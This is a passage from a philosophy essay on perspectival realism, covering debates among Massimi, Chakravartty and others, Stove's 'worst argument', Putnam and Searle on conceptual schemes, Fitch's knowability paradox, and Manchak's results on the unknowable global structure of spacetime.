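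Massimi has two replies. The first is that the models contradict each other only if each is supposed to state the nucleus's essential properties, and a realist can reject that assumption. But this doesn't explain what the liquid drop model gets right about the nucleus. Her second reply is that scientists use some models to explore what is possible. Her examples come from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where physicists use many incompatible models to narrow down which new particles might exist. The incompatibility isn't a problem there, since most of the possibilities have to be false. This reply is less helpful with the nucleus, because physicists already know that it exists and use their models to explain how it behaves.

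### Chakravartty's dilemma

Chakravartty thinks that realists can deal with inconsistent models without perspectivism. He starts from dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. Salt has a disposition to dissolve, which shows itself in fresh water but not in water already saturated with salt. It has this disposition whoever describes it, and nobody concludes that salt is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another.

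He treats conflicting models the same way. Light produces wave-like effects in some experiments, and this fact does not hold only within the wave theory. Similarly, one could say that a heavy nucleus is disposed to release energy when it splits, and that a nucleus with a magic number of protons is disposed to resist breaking up. These statements are consistent, and a physicist can accept both without deciding whether the nucleus is really a drop or a set of shells.

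If models give people knowledge of perspective-independent dispositions, perspectivism looks like ordinary realism under another name. If they do not, it is hard to see why perspectivism counts as a kind of realism. Perspectivists could say that non-perspectival facts exist but nobody can know them, in which case models seem to be only useful tools. Or they could say that there are no such facts and that scientists with different theories literally live in different worlds, a view Chakravartty finds hard to make coherent.

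Chakravartty's own solution preserves knowledge of the nucleus by reducing what there is to learn from the models, a drawback he accepts. Many realists want to know what a nucleus is like inside as well as how it behaves. Chemists can explain salt's solubility by the structure of salt and water, but Chakravartty denies that every disposition needs such an explanation before people can claim to know about it.

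Massimi has addressed this challenge since *Scientific perspectivism* (Massimi 2012). Her later work accepts perspective-independent facts, which puts her on the first side of the dilemma, but she denies that this makes her an ordinary realist. She says an ordinary realist requires only that a claim correspond to the world, while she also wants an account of how particular communities came to be entitled to it. This is a real difference of emphasis, but most realists could agree that Newton's reasons for his claims depended on the instruments and standards of his time. Her realism about phenomena brings her even closer to Chakravartty, because his dispositions are also supposed to hold across different models.

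The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different reply from Mazviita Chirimuuta. She thinks that critics treat perspectives as merely partial or shaped by people's interests, and forget that scientists learn by interacting with things. She suggests touch as a better comparison than vision, because nobody can feel an object's weight or texture without handling it. Critics of this proposal point out that astronomers cannot handle the stars.

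### How much a realist can concede

Votsis asks how much perspectivism a realist could accept. He sets a low threshold for realism, requiring only that scientists be able to say something nontrivial and at least partly true about objective features of the world, including features that nobody can observe without instruments.

He argues that some perspectives are plainly better than others, since the right drugs cure a bacterial infection and reading a book does not. Different models can represent different features of one thing, but this does not threaten realism. A more serious challenge to realism is the claim that there are always rival models of the same features that fit the evidence equally well. The models of the nucleus do not clearly support that claim, because each fits different evidence.

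The most radical view Votsis considers is that things have no unique structure at all. The philosopher Roman Frigg defends a version of it with the example of methane, a molecule whose four hydrogen atoms lie at the corners of a tetrahedron around a carbon atom. One can describe a tetrahedron as four objects, the corners, with lines connecting each pair, or as six objects, the edges, some of which intersect. Because these structures have different numbers of objects, they do not match, and Frigg concludes that methane has no single structure.

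Votsis replies that the description in terms of corners fits the chemical evidence better, since measurements show that the molecule's mass is at the centre and the corners, and nothing physical corresponds to the edges. Even without that evidence, Frigg's conclusion would not follow. Each edge is a pair of corners, and two edges intersect when they share a corner, so anyone who has the first description can work out the second. The two descriptions look more like the station's and the ship's measurements of the flashing lamp than like accounts of different worlds.

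Hasok Chang, another philosopher of science, argues that perspectivists must treat ontology as perspectival, as well as knowledge. People can think about nature only through concepts, he says, and different sets of concepts come with different accounts of what exists. But moving from how people have access to the world to what exists in it requires a separate argument. Votsis agrees that nobody can think about the world without concepts, but he thinks some concepts could still fit it better than others.

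### Communities and reference frames

Perspectivists in the philosophy of science and in physics both reject the view from nowhere, and some philosophers have connected the two, among them Peter Evans with his idea of "perspectival objectivity". Ruyant (2025), in *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract*, argues that the two groups mean different things by "perspective". A concrete perspective belongs to a particular observer, physical system or situation, like the direction from which someone approaches a gate. Many people can share an abstract perspective, such as a type of instrument or a theory, at different times and places.

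Ruyant also distinguishes three ways to treat apparently conflicting claims from different perspectives. One can deny that there are relative facts and explain the conflict as an error or a mere difference in presentation. One can accept relative facts but hold that they depend on absolute ones, as "the gate is on the left for Ana" depends on where Ana and the gate are and which way she is facing. Or one can hold that relative facts are at least as basic as absolute ones. Ruyant puts Massimi in the first group because she rejects perspectival facts. He puts Giere there too, at least on instruments, because Giere says that scientists whose instruments disagree would look for a fault in one of them rather than accept the result as a "curiosity of nature".

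Ruyant thinks the third option is much easier to defend for concrete perspectives. Defenders of relational quantum mechanics take quantum theory to be valid for everyone, and they can use it to reason about what is the case relative to other systems. If theories were also irreducibly perspectival, scientists would need something more general to connect them, and that would either be non-perspectival or raise the same problem again. Massimi avoids this regress by holding that the facts do not depend on perspective.

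Her denial of perspectival facts therefore goes beyond the claim that scientific knowledge depends on a perspective. Knowledge can depend on a perspective without any facts being relative to one. Physicists needed particular instruments and theories to discover that a gold nucleus contains 79 protons, but the number of protons is not relative to those instruments and theories.

It also doesn't rule out relative facts. When perspectival realists call the world perspective-independent, they mean that it is independent of the perspectives of scientific communities. A fact can be independent of every community and still hold only relative to a physical system. For example, the time between the lamp's two flashes is relative to a reference frame, but a community that still used Newton's mechanics would wrongly calculate that it was the same for the station and the ship. Someone could therefore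 combine Massimi's account of knowledge with strong perspectivalism about physics.

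## Whether limited access means no access to facts

Massimi's account of knowledge leaves room for strong perspectivalism but gives nobody a reason to accept it. A popular argument tries to supply one. It starts from the limits on what anyone can know and ends by doubting that there are any perspective-neutral facts:

1. All knowing is from a perspective.
2. So we know only how things are from that perspective.
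3. So we never know the facts themselves.
4. So we have no reason to believe in them.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, but step 2 can mean two different things. It may mean that whenever we know how things are, we know it from some perspective, which only restates step 1. Or it may mean that all we ever know are claims of the form "relative to this perspective, things are so". Step 3 depends on this second meaning, which step 1 doesn't support.

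Ana had to stand in the street to find out that the office building has a revolving door, but the fact she learned is about the building, not about where she stood. Similarly, someone who needs glasses to read can still read about any subject.

Step 3 would be doubtful even on the second meaning. If Ana knows only that the door is on the left relative to her, she still knows something, and Ben can know it too. Step 3 follows only if this second-order fact is itself relative, which is a far more controversial claim than step 1.

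### Stove's worst argument

David Stove, a philosopher at Sydney University, ran a competition in 1985 to find the worst argument in the world. *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World* (Franklin, 2002) reports that half the marks were for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers had endorsed it. Stove awarded himself the prize for the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only through our own forms of perception or conceptual schemes, and so we cannot know them as they are in themselves.

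Some argue that we can know things only under the conditions that make knowledge possible, so we cannot know them as they are in themselves. Stove parodied this by arguing that we can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat them as they are in themselves. Alan Olding parodied it as "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see."

Stove found an early case in George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that physical objects exist only in minds. Berkeley argued that nobody can conceive of a tree that exists unthought of, because anyone who tries is thinking of it. The tree is indeed being thought of at that moment, but it doesn't follow that it ever depended on thought. People can think about trees that grew before there were any people.

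The philosopher of science Arthur Fine gave a more recent version. He argued that whatever we observe or interact with is not independent of us, and that we get information only about "interacted-with-things". Franklin agrees with another critic, Alan Musgrave, that hyphens like these are a warning sign. Fine could make a better point, which is that an interaction can change the thing we are trying to observe. But whether it does, and by how much, depends on the case, so we can't infer it just from the fact that observation involves interaction.

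Some sociologists of science have made a related argument that if brains and social pressures cause scientists to hold their theories, then the facts play no part in explaining why they hold them. Franklin responds with the example of a pocket calculator. The wiring explains why the display shows 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. But engineers chose that wiring because 2 + 2 is 4, so a full explanation includes both the wiring and the arithmetic. If the calculator showed 5, the wiring alone would explain the mistake.

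Franklin does not put every sceptical or idealist argument in this class. Kant, for example, had separate arguments about geometry and about the contradictions he thought reason falls into. Lovat (2017), in *The Loss of the Great Outdoors*, also defends Kant, and argues that one of Kant's critics, the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, is the one who relies on Stove's fallacy.

### Descriptions and what they describe

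John Searle, in *La construcción de la realidad social* (2020), the Spanish edition of his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*, defends "external realism", the claim that reality exists independently of our representations of it. He accepts that every description uses concepts, and that we choose them more or less arbitrarily. For example, someone could draw a chalk line across a book and the table under it, and call the enclosed object a "klurg". Once we have decided what the word means, whether there is a klurg in the next room does not depend on us.

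Searle takes an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The sentence "There is water in the refrigerator" can be true or false depending on the speaker's interests. If the refrigerator is damp but has no water to drink, for example, the sentence is false when the speaker is offering a thirsty guest a drink and true when the question is whether anything in there is damp. Winograd concluded that reality does not exist independently of our representations. Searle replies that the speaker's interests determine which claim the speaker is making, but not what is in the refrigerator.

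Searle makes the same reply to the biologist Humberto Maturana, who held that nervous systems construct their own reality. Human brains construct our picture of the world by interacting with each other, but it does not follow that they construct the world itself. Searle also asks whether human interactions are supposed to have constructed the brains too.

In Hvorecký and Koťátko's 2012 collection *Philosophy of John Searle*, Tomáš Marvan reports the version of this reply that bears most directly on perspectives. All cognition takes place within some cognitive system, including any thought about how the system relates to the world, so nobody can step outside the system to compare the two. Searle accepts this, but points out that people inside the system can still know a reality that exists independently of it.

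Relativity is sometimes deeper than Searle's favourite examples suggest. He weighs 160 in pounds and 73 in kilograms, and these numbers don't conflict because they report one weight in different units. But the 5 seconds and 4 seconds between the flashes of the lamp are in the same unit, and they differ because the time itself is relative to a reference frame. So Searle's reply defeats the inference from "we describe things only from a perspective" to "the facts are relative", but it cannot show that no facts are relative, which physicists have to settle case by case.

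### A world with sixteen states

We can check the argument from limited access exactly with a small model. Suppose there are only four yes-or-no questions about the office building. Is the front door open? Is the flag on the roof up? Is the fire escape lowered? Is the number of bricks in the rear wall even? The answers give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states. Suppose the door is open, the flag is up, the fire escape is not lowered and the number of bricks is even. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the actual state is 1101.

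Ana can see the door and the flag. Ben can see the flag and the fire escape. Nobody has counted the bricks.

| | What they know | States still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Door open, flag up | 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 |
| Ben | Flag up, fire escape not lowered | 0100, 0101, 1100, 1101 |
| Ana and Ben together | All three | 1100, 1101 |

Each of them can rule out twelve states alone. When they telephone each other, they can rule out fourteen. They still can't tell whether the number of bricks is odd or even, so neither knows the whole state of the building.

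In this model, everybody's knowledge is partial and depends on where they stand, but Ana and Ben each know two plain facts about the building. An argument is invalid if its premises can be true while its conclusion is false, and one possible case is enough to show this. So limited access does not imply that people have no access to the facts.

The model assumes perspective-neutral facts from the start, so it does not prove that the real world contains them. Its sixteen states form a single list that applies to both Ana and Ben, and one of them is the actual state. Strong perspectivalists will say that this list is an unacknowledged view from nowhere.

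Suppose that Ana finds the flag up and Ben finds it down at the same moment. No state on the list fits both findings, so under the assumption, one of them has made a mistake. If facts are relative, the flag can be up relative to Ana and down relative to Ben, and neither is wrong. Nobody would say this about a flag, but some physicists say it about the results of quantum measurements, and they have arguments from quantum theory for doing so. Those arguments directly challenge the single list, unlike the argument from limited access, because people could have limited access whether or not there is a single list.

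### Two arguments from humility

Adlam thinks that many physicists who write about perspectives are moved by epistemic humility, meaning an awareness of how limited human knowledge is. She notes that Rovelli, in seminars in 2024, went from the remark that people live between ignorance and certainty to the claim that events exist only relative to one another. She sets out two arguments that might lie behind such a move. The first leads to moderate perspectivalism:

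1. Realistic observers always have limited access to reality.
2. So everything they can directly experience has passed through the filter of those limits.
3. Perspective-neutral facts, by definition, have not passed through any such filter.
4. So perspective-neutral facts cannot express anything that a realistic observer could directly experience.

Adlam claims only that humility gives this conclusion some support, and even that depends on what "filter" means. If it means that people learn facts through limited senses, the argument comes close to Stove's. Ana's eyes filter what she sees, but a fact she learns through them could still be perspective-neutral. The argument works better if step 2 is about descriptions of how things look or register to someone, since such a description does involve a possible observer. Adlam also has a reason for her conclusion that does not rely on humility.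 She quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who points out that anyone using special relativity to predict how nearby charged bodies will move has to choose a coordinate system tied to some physical frame.

Her second argument leads to strong perspectivalism:

1. Realistic observers always have limited access to reality.
2. So scientific enquiry can yield only knowledge that is relative to a perspective.
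3. So scientific enquiry cannot give us evidence for facts that are not relative to a perspective.
4. So, by Ockham's razor, we should believe that there are no such facts.

Adlam rejects this argument, objecting that its conclusion undermines its first premise and that step 2 overlooks how scientific communities can know more than any individual can. Step 3 also has a problem, because evidence can be tied to a perspective even when what it is evidence for is not. In the early twentieth century, physicists who watched tiny grains jiggle in water under a microscope got good evidence for atoms, which none of them could see. Similarly, the crews of the space station and the ship measure different times and distances between the two flashes, but both can work out the same squared interval.

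Suppose, though, that step 3 is true. Ockham's razor is the principle that one should not assume more than one needs to explain the evidence. People often apply it to things that nobody could detect, such as an invisible dragon that leaves no footprints. But a lack of evidence for something counts against it only if the evidence would probably have turned up if the thing existed. Let $N$ be the claim that there are perspective-neutral facts and $E$ any result that scientists might obtain. Probability theory gives the rule for updating one's confidence in $N$:

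$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}N \mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not-}N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}N)}.$$

According to step 3, no result could favour $N$, so the last fraction is never greater than 1. It can never be less than 1 either, because the probabilities of all the possible results add up to 1 whether or not $N$ is true. If one result were less likely given $N$, some other result would have to be more likely. So if science can't provide evidence for perspective-neutral facts, it can't provide evidence against them.

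The razor can therefore support strong perspectivalism only on grounds of simplicity. Strong perspectivalism does look simpler than Adlam's moderate view, because it has one kind of fact and hers has two. But a view on which all relative facts depend on neutral ones also needs only one basic kind, so strong perspectivalism is no simpler than that view in this respect. It may also need more facts than its opponents do. If a hundred people look at the flag, a believer in neutral facts can say that there is one fact about it and that all hundred know it. A strong perspectivalist has a hundred facts, one relative to each person, and still has to explain why they match.

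Even when the razor does apply, it may justify only leaving something out of a theory, which is weaker than denying that it exists. Nobody needs the number of bricks in the rear wall to explain anything Ana or Ben has seen. They have no reason to believe that the number is even, or that there is no number.

### Putnam and Rorty on idle facts

The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Richard Rorty also attacked the idea of facts that are independent of all description. Stove's criticism does not refute them, because they had an argument that does not start from ignorance. They objected that the idea of facts that nobody's concepts have shaped doesn't help anyone decide what to believe, and that nobody can say what such a fact would be.

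Putnam's best-known example is a world that contains only three individuals, A, B and C. By ordinary standards it contains three objects. The Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski counted any combination of objects as a further object, so on his system there are seven: A, B, C, A+B, A+C, B+C and A+B+C. (For $n$ individuals the total is $2^n - 1$.) Putnam thought the question of how many objects there really are has no answer until someone decides what to count as an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* states the conclusion in general form, that it makes no sense to ask what the world contains independently of how we conceive of it.

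Searle replies that there really are three objects by one standard and seven by the other. The sentence "There are exactly three objects" expresses a different statement in each system, and the two do not conflict. He thinks Putnam conflated the claim that reality exists independently of our representations with the claim that there is exactly one correct set of concepts for describing it. The example refutes only the second claim. It even seems to presuppose the first, since there has to be something for people to count in different ways.

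In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Putnam challenged the idea that the world is like dough, which people cut into different shapes with different concepts. He asked what the parts of the dough are. We can't answer "A, B and C" without choosing one way of counting, but if we refuse to answer, we have said very little about the world.

Marvan, who is a realist himself, makes a similar point in Hvorecký and Koťátko's collection. Searle says only that there is some way things are, and Marvan worries that this is compatible with a world that has no structure until people describe it. He would rather say that the world contains giraffes and supernovae, whether or not anyone has words for them. Searle answers in the same volume that he doesn't think the world is a shapeless lump. He keeps his realism minimal because scientists might turn out to be wrong about everything on Marvan's list. If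 physicists gave up the atomic theory, realists would need to be able to say that things had been some way all along, and that the old theory was wrong about it.

Facts that do not depend on our concepts therefore explain at least one thing, namely what a whole community is wrong about when it is wrong. Rorty thought we could account for such errors without them. In a passage Adlam quotes, Rorty says that whatever good the idea of objectivity has done could come equally well from a community that seeks "both intersubjective agreement and novelty". On this view, to say that a theory everybody accepts might be false is to say that someone may come up with a better one. This plausibly describes how scientists correct each other, since they never compare a theory with a fact that nobody has conceptualised. But it is a less plausible explanation of why so many new ideas fail when people test them,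 however much the community wants them to succeed.

In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Rorty accepted that the world is out there but denied that truth is, arguing that truth belongs to sentences and that people make sentences. Searle would agree that people make sentences, but would add that making a sentence does not make it true.

Franklin is less generous to another of Putnam's arguments, which concerns how words refer to things. Putnam used a theorem of logic to argue that a theory always has interpretations its users did not intend. Suppose Ana is in the street and Ben is in the yard. The sentence "Ana is in the street" is true, and it remains true if someone interprets "Ana" as a name for Ben and "in the street" as meaning in the yard. Its truth alone therefore does not settle whom it is about. A natural reply is that "Ana" refers to Ana because of the causal connections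 between her and the people who use the name. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, which also has unintended interpretations. Franklin thinks Putnam's answer amounts to saying that we can talk about things only by using words, so we cannot talk about things as they are in themselves. Defenders of the causal account can add that the connections themselves tie the name to Ana, whether or not anyone has a theory about them.

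Even if Putnam is right that what exists is relative to a conceptual scheme, it doesn't follow that anything is the case relative to an atom, which has no concepts. Second-order facts, about what exists relative to a given scheme, are also not relative on this account, at least in his example. It is true even for people who count the ordinary way that there are seven objects by Leśniewski's standard, and they can check it.

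### When access is distorted as well as partial

So far Ana and Ben have been right about everything they could see. Partial evidence like this leaves some false possibilities open but never rules out the truth, as distorted evidence can. Suppose a reflection in the glass makes the open front door look shut to Ana. She now thinks the state must be 0100, 0101, 0110 or 0111, which excludes the actual state, 1101.

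Pooling evidence with Ben will not help Ana, because he can't see the door. Their combined evidence leaves them with 0100 and 0101, which are both wrong. If Ana had made her mistake about the flag instead, no state would fit all their evidence, and they would know that there was a mistake but not who had made it. Observers can catch each other's mistakes only where their evidence overlaps, and even then they will miss a mistake that all of them make.

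Giere's point that instruments contribute to their own output gives this worry some substance, and Franklin agrees that the problem is real. He objects to the jump, in Stove's worst argument, from the question of how to get beyond our own perspective to the conclusion that we cannot. He describes three kinds of answer to that question.

Some philosophers think that people do not have to get beyond anything to reach the world, because they are already in direct contact with it, much as a thermostat is. Franklin thinks this view does not fit well with what scientists know about perception, which depends on what happens inside the head.

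Others have thought people need help from God. Richard Taylor imagined a train passenger who sees stones on a hillside that spell out a welcome to Wales. A passenger who thinks the stones rolled there by chance can't also take them as a reason to believe that the train is entering Wales. Taylor thought the same goes for our senses: if a blind natural process produced them, we have no right to treat what we perceive as information about the world. One reply is that natural selection favours animals with reliable senses, but all the evidence for natural selection comes through the senses.

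The third answer is that a real external world is the best explanation of our experience. Franklin considers this the most moderate option, but he admits that philosophers cannot yet say exactly what makes one explanation better than another, or why Berkeley's explanation is worse than the ordinary one.

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony proposed what he called "closing the circle", a way for people to make progress without first answering the sceptic. In the passage that Adlam quotes, Shimony treats the person who knows as a natural system that interacts with other natural systems, so the "I" who makes an observation is the same thing as the body that a scientist could study from outside. People can therefore use what they know about the world to investigate how they come to know it, and then use the results to correct what they thought they knew.

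A thermometer shows how this works on a small scale. Suppose that someone puts a thermometer at 20 degrees into 95 grams of water at 80 degrees, and that it takes as much heat to warm the thermometer as to warm 5 grams of water. The water warms the thermometer and the thermometer cools the water. If no heat escapes, both end up at

$$\frac{95 \times 80 + 5 \times 20}{100} = 77 \text{ degrees.}$$

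The reading of 77 is lower than the water's temperature before the measurement. Fine could have had this kind of interference in mind. But someone who knows how the thermometer affects the water can still use it to measure the temperature of the undisturbed water, by calculating backwards from the reading: $(100 \times 77 - 5 \times 20)/95 = 80$.

Adlam gives a more ambitious example from thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. On one interpretation, thermodynamics describes what agents can achieve with a limited set of ways to manipulate physical systems. Physicists who see it this way are studying their own limits, and they can ask which features of the theory come from those limits and which come from the systems themselves.

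The procedure is circular. To correct the thermometer, someone needs to know how much heat it takes to warm it, which they can find out only by measuring with other instruments. Doctors who test people's eyesight have to use their own eyes. But the procedure can still reveal errors and limits in the senses, rather than simply confirming that they are reliable. People have used their senses to discover that a straight stick looks bent in water, that some people are colour-blind, and that nobody can see X-rays.

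Shimony's method of closing the circle can find local faults by relying on whatever else is working, but it cannot rule out a distortion that affects everything at once. If Descartes's evil demon were producing all of someone's experiences, it could also produce reassuring results from the eye test.

But total scepticism doesn't support strong perspectivalism. Someone who fears that a demon is deceiving them thinks there is a way things are and that they may be badly wrong about it. Searle suspects that many philosophers deny an independent reality to escape this fear. If there is nothing behind the appearances, there is nothing for them to misrepresent. That explains why the denial is attractive, but it isn't evidence that the denial is true. People who accept it for this reason also lose the simplest account of what Ana got wrong about the door.

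## Truths that no observer can know

Somebody else can correct Ana's mistake about the door, because anyone who walks up to the entrance will find it open. People who believe in a third-person reality often go further and say that there are truths about it that no one can know. Adlam wants to keep such a reality while accepting that "we will never know all of the facts" about it.

How much this commits her to depends on which truths she means. Some are unknown only because nobody has looked, such as the number of bricks in the rear wall, which anyone could count in an afternoon.

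People can learn some other truths only by helping each other. Neither Ana nor Ben can see whether the front door was open when the fire escape came down, but they can work it out by telephone. Adlam points out that a community can also know how its members' perspectives are related, which nobody could learn from any one of them.

The controversial truths are those that no observer could discover, whatever help they had. The shortest argument that such truths exist is nine lines long.

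### Fitch's argument

The American logician Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an anonymous referee had sent him the earliest version in 1945, and in 2005 researchers discovered that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church. The argument challenges the knowability principle, the claim that every truth is one that somebody could know. Berkeley, Peirce, Putnam and the British philosopher Michael Dummett, among others, have arguably held some version of this principle.

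Suppose the number of bricks in the rear wall is even, but a demolition crew knocks the wall down before anyone counts them, so nobody ever knows that the number is even. Let $p$ stand for "the number of bricks is even" and $Kp$ for "somebody knows at some time that $p$". The symbols $\neg$, $\land$, $\Diamond$ and $\Box$ mean "not", "and", "possibly" and "necessarily".

| Line | Claim | Reason |
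|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every truth can be known | The knowability principle |
| 2 | $p \land \neg Kp$ | The number is even and nobody ever knows it |
| 3 | $\Diamond K(p \land \neg Kp)$ | From 1 and 2, since line 2 is a truth |
| 4 | $K(p \land \neg Kp)$ | Suppose that somebody does know line 2 |
| 5 | $Kp \land K\neg Kp$ | Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them |
| 6 | $Kp \land \neg Kp$ | Whatever somebody knows is true |
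| 7 | $\neg K(p \land \neg Kp)$ | Line 6 is a contradiction, so line 4 is false |
| 8 | $\Box \neg K(p \land \neg Kp)$ | Lines 4 to 7 used no facts about the wall, so line 7 holds necessarily |
| 9 | $\neg\Diamond K(p \land \neg Kp)$ | From 8 |

Line 9 contradicts line 3, so lines 1 and 2 cannot both be true. The same goes for any other truth in place of $p$. Anyone who insists that every truth can be known must therefore deny that there are unknown truths, and in ordinary logic this means that every truth is known by somebody at some time. Nearly everybody would rather give up line 1.

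Nobody can know that a particular statement is a Fitch truth. Once the wall has gone, for example, we know that either "the number was even and nobody ever knows it" or "the number was odd and nobody ever knows it" is true, but nobody could know which.

But the argument doesn't show that the bricks were impossible to count. If someone had counted them in time, they would have known $p$, and line 2 would have been false. Even in a world where everything is easy to inspect, there would be Fitch truths if some things were never inspected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "structural unknowability", meaning it comes from logic alone, and contrasts it with a more substantial kind that would come from the subject matter.

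The argument also does not refute strong perspectivalism, which does not include the knowability principle. On this view, a particle can have a position relative to an atom even if nobody can know about it.

### Rewording the principle

Dummett responded in 2001 by applying the principle only to basic statements, those not built out of simpler ones. If we treat "the number of bricks is even" as basic, it can be true only if somebody could know it. "The number is even and nobody knows it" is a compound whose truth depends on the truth of its parts, so Dummett does not have to say that anyone could know it. Tennant (2002) objects that this restriction excludes too much, since people can plainly know many compound truths.

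Tennant's proposal exempts only statements that logic prevents anyone from knowing. He calls a statement Cartesian if supposing that somebody knows it does not lead to a contradiction, and he holds that all Cartesian truths are knowable. Critics complained that the only reason for the restriction was to avoid the paradox. Tennant replied that philosophers often refine a principle by excluding odd cases, and that the interesting dispute is whether anything is unknowable for reasons other than logic.

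Timothy Williamson looked for a paradox that Tennant's restriction would not block. Suppose there is a fragment of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it, and let $n$ be the number of books on Williamson's desk. Then the statement "There is a fragment there, and if anyone ever knows that there is, $n$ is even" is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. If somebody could know this statement, there is a possible case in which they know about the fragment and $n$ is even. But whether a given number is even doesn't vary from one possible case to another, so $n$ is even. The same reasoning with "odd" in place of "even" proves that $n$ is odd. Tennant answered that one of the two statements is not Cartesian. If there are 13 books, for example, supposing that somebody knows the first statement implies that 13 is even.

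In *Possible knowledge of unknown truth* (2010), Dorothy Edgington instead argues that people in one situation can know things about another. A history could be like ours until the day before the demolition, when a surveyor stays late and counts the bricks. She could reason that if she had gone home, the number would still have been even and nobody would ever have known. She would therefore know something about a situation like ours that nobody in that situation could know. Edgington's principle is that if something is true in an actual situation, there is a possible situation in which somebody knows that it is true in the actual one.

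Williamson doubts that the surveyor's thought is about our situation in particular. Things could have gone in countless ways if she had left early, and she has no contact with any of them. If she says "actually", she refers to her own situation. Edgington replies that the surveyor shares the relevant part of our history, and that a situation, unlike a whole possible world, does not have to be specified in every detail.

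Some defenders of the principle, including Dummett in his later work, keep it unrestricted and change the logic. In intuitionistic logic, developed for a proof-based view of mathematics, the denial of a statement's denial does not in general imply the statement. This blocks the final step, from "there are no unknown truths" to "every truth is known by somebody". But as Tennant notes, it still follows that any proposition nobody ever knows is false. If nobody ever learns that the number of bricks in the wall was even, then it was not even. Such a result might be tolerable in mathematics, but it is very hard to believe about physical objects such as walls.

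Under each of the first three proposals, the world doesn't depend on what people actually know. Dummett holds that every basic fact could be known by some possible investigator, while Tennant holds that all facts, basic or not, are knowable unless logic makes them unknowable. Edgington holds that some possible knower could know even Fitch truths. A realist could accept any of these principles as a fortunate fact about how well investigators could do in a world like ours, but cannot accept Dummett's further claim that truth has to be understood in terms of what people could find out.

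### Truths beyond conception

Everyone can understand the statement about the bricks, but in *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel argues that there may also be truths that human beings could not even formulate. He imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine. They could know a great deal about the world, but they could never understand general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory would be just as true if these people were the only thinkers. If one of them suspected that there were things about the world that none of them could ever understand, he would be right.

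Nagel thinks we could be in the same position. There might be beings who could understand things that we can't, and even if there are no such beings, the things they would have understood might still exist.

We can see what the nine-year-olds in the story are missing, but nobody we know of can see what we might be missing, so the argument depends on an analogy. The analogy gives us a good reason not to treat the limits of our concepts as the limits of the world. It does not show that anything is beyond every possible mind, because we understand every example of what the nine-year-olds miss.

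Nagel's main opponent here was the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that is largely true but wholly untranslatable into our own. We understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true through statements like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. If no translation were possible, Davidson thought, we would not know what we meant by calling the sentence true, or even have grounds for calling it part of a language.

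Nagel replies that the nine-year-olds could use the same argument to rule out general relativity. Davidson's defenders can say that his argument works best against completely untranslatable conceptual schemes, whereas the nine-year-olds share most of our everyday beliefs. They could understand a physicist who talked about telescopes and clocks, and might infer from the rest that they were missing something. Davidson also discussed partial failures of translation, and argued that in such cases we could not clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. But that doesn't show that the nine-year-olds could understand everything.

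The disagreement is therefore about whether "true" means anything to a speaker beyond the sentences they could understand. Nagel thinks someone can say there are truths they will never grasp, even if they can't state any of them, much as someone can say there are numbers nobody will ever write down.

Davidson offers strong perspectivalists little support. He wanted to abandon the idea that truth is relative to a scheme, and insisted he was keeping objective truth.

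### The shape of spacetime

The overall structure of spacetime is physics' candidate for a truth that people can describe in detail but cannot know. In 1977 the philosopher David Malament conjectured that observations almost never determine this structure. Manchak (2009) proved a stronger version of the conjecture in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*

Nothing travels faster than light, so an observer at a given event can have received signals only from the region that physicists call the event's past light cone. Malament and Manchak generously assume that observers know everything that happens inside this region. They call a spacetime A observationally indistinguishable from another spacetime B if every past light cone in A has an exact counterpart somewhere in B.

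To prove the theorem, Manchak starts with A and builds a suitable B. Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, gives a simplified version:

1. Choose an infinite list of events in A whose past light cones together cover the whole of A.
2. Take infinitely many copies of A.
3. Join each copy to the next with a wormhole, by cutting a slit in both and attaching the edges of one slit to the edges of the other.
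4. Place the slits so that every second copy keeps one of the listed light cones intact. The copies in between act as buffers.

The resulting chain is B. Every past light cone in A fits inside one on the list, so an intact copy of it appears somewhere in B. Someone in A who sees everything in their past light cone still can't tell whether they are in A or B.

The proof assumes general relativity and requires that A have no "God point", an event from which an observer could see all of spacetime. Some solutions of Einstein's equations have such points, but they also allow a kind of time travel. The construction leaves every small neighbourhood unchanged, so it doesn't help to assume that the laws people find near the earth hold everywhere.

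In *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, Linford (2026) uses such results to ask whether all of physical reality had a beginning. He argues that a beginning requires at least a finite past at every point and a direction of time that is consistent throughout spacetime. Manchak proved in 2016 that any spacetime is indistinguishable, in Malament's sense, from one that lacks such a direction. So even if there was a beginning, no amount of astronomical data could rule out a universe without one.

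Cooperating would not help observers either. Manchak says that all possible observations from every place and time in A would still fail to distinguish it from B. This is true if the observations are treated as separate records. Someone who also had a map of how all the light cones overlap could fit them together to reconstruct A. But nobody in A could ever have the complete map, because a place where all that information was available would be a God point.

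Many people find the chain of wormholes too artificial to take seriously. In *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes*, Fano and Cinti (2021) propose an extra condition for a spacetime to count as physically reasonable, and show that Manchak's constructions do not meet it. Manchak accepts that the chain may be artificial, but says it is meant to refute the claim that all possible observations would be enough. If cosmologists exclude B because of its overall shape, they need a justification other than observation.

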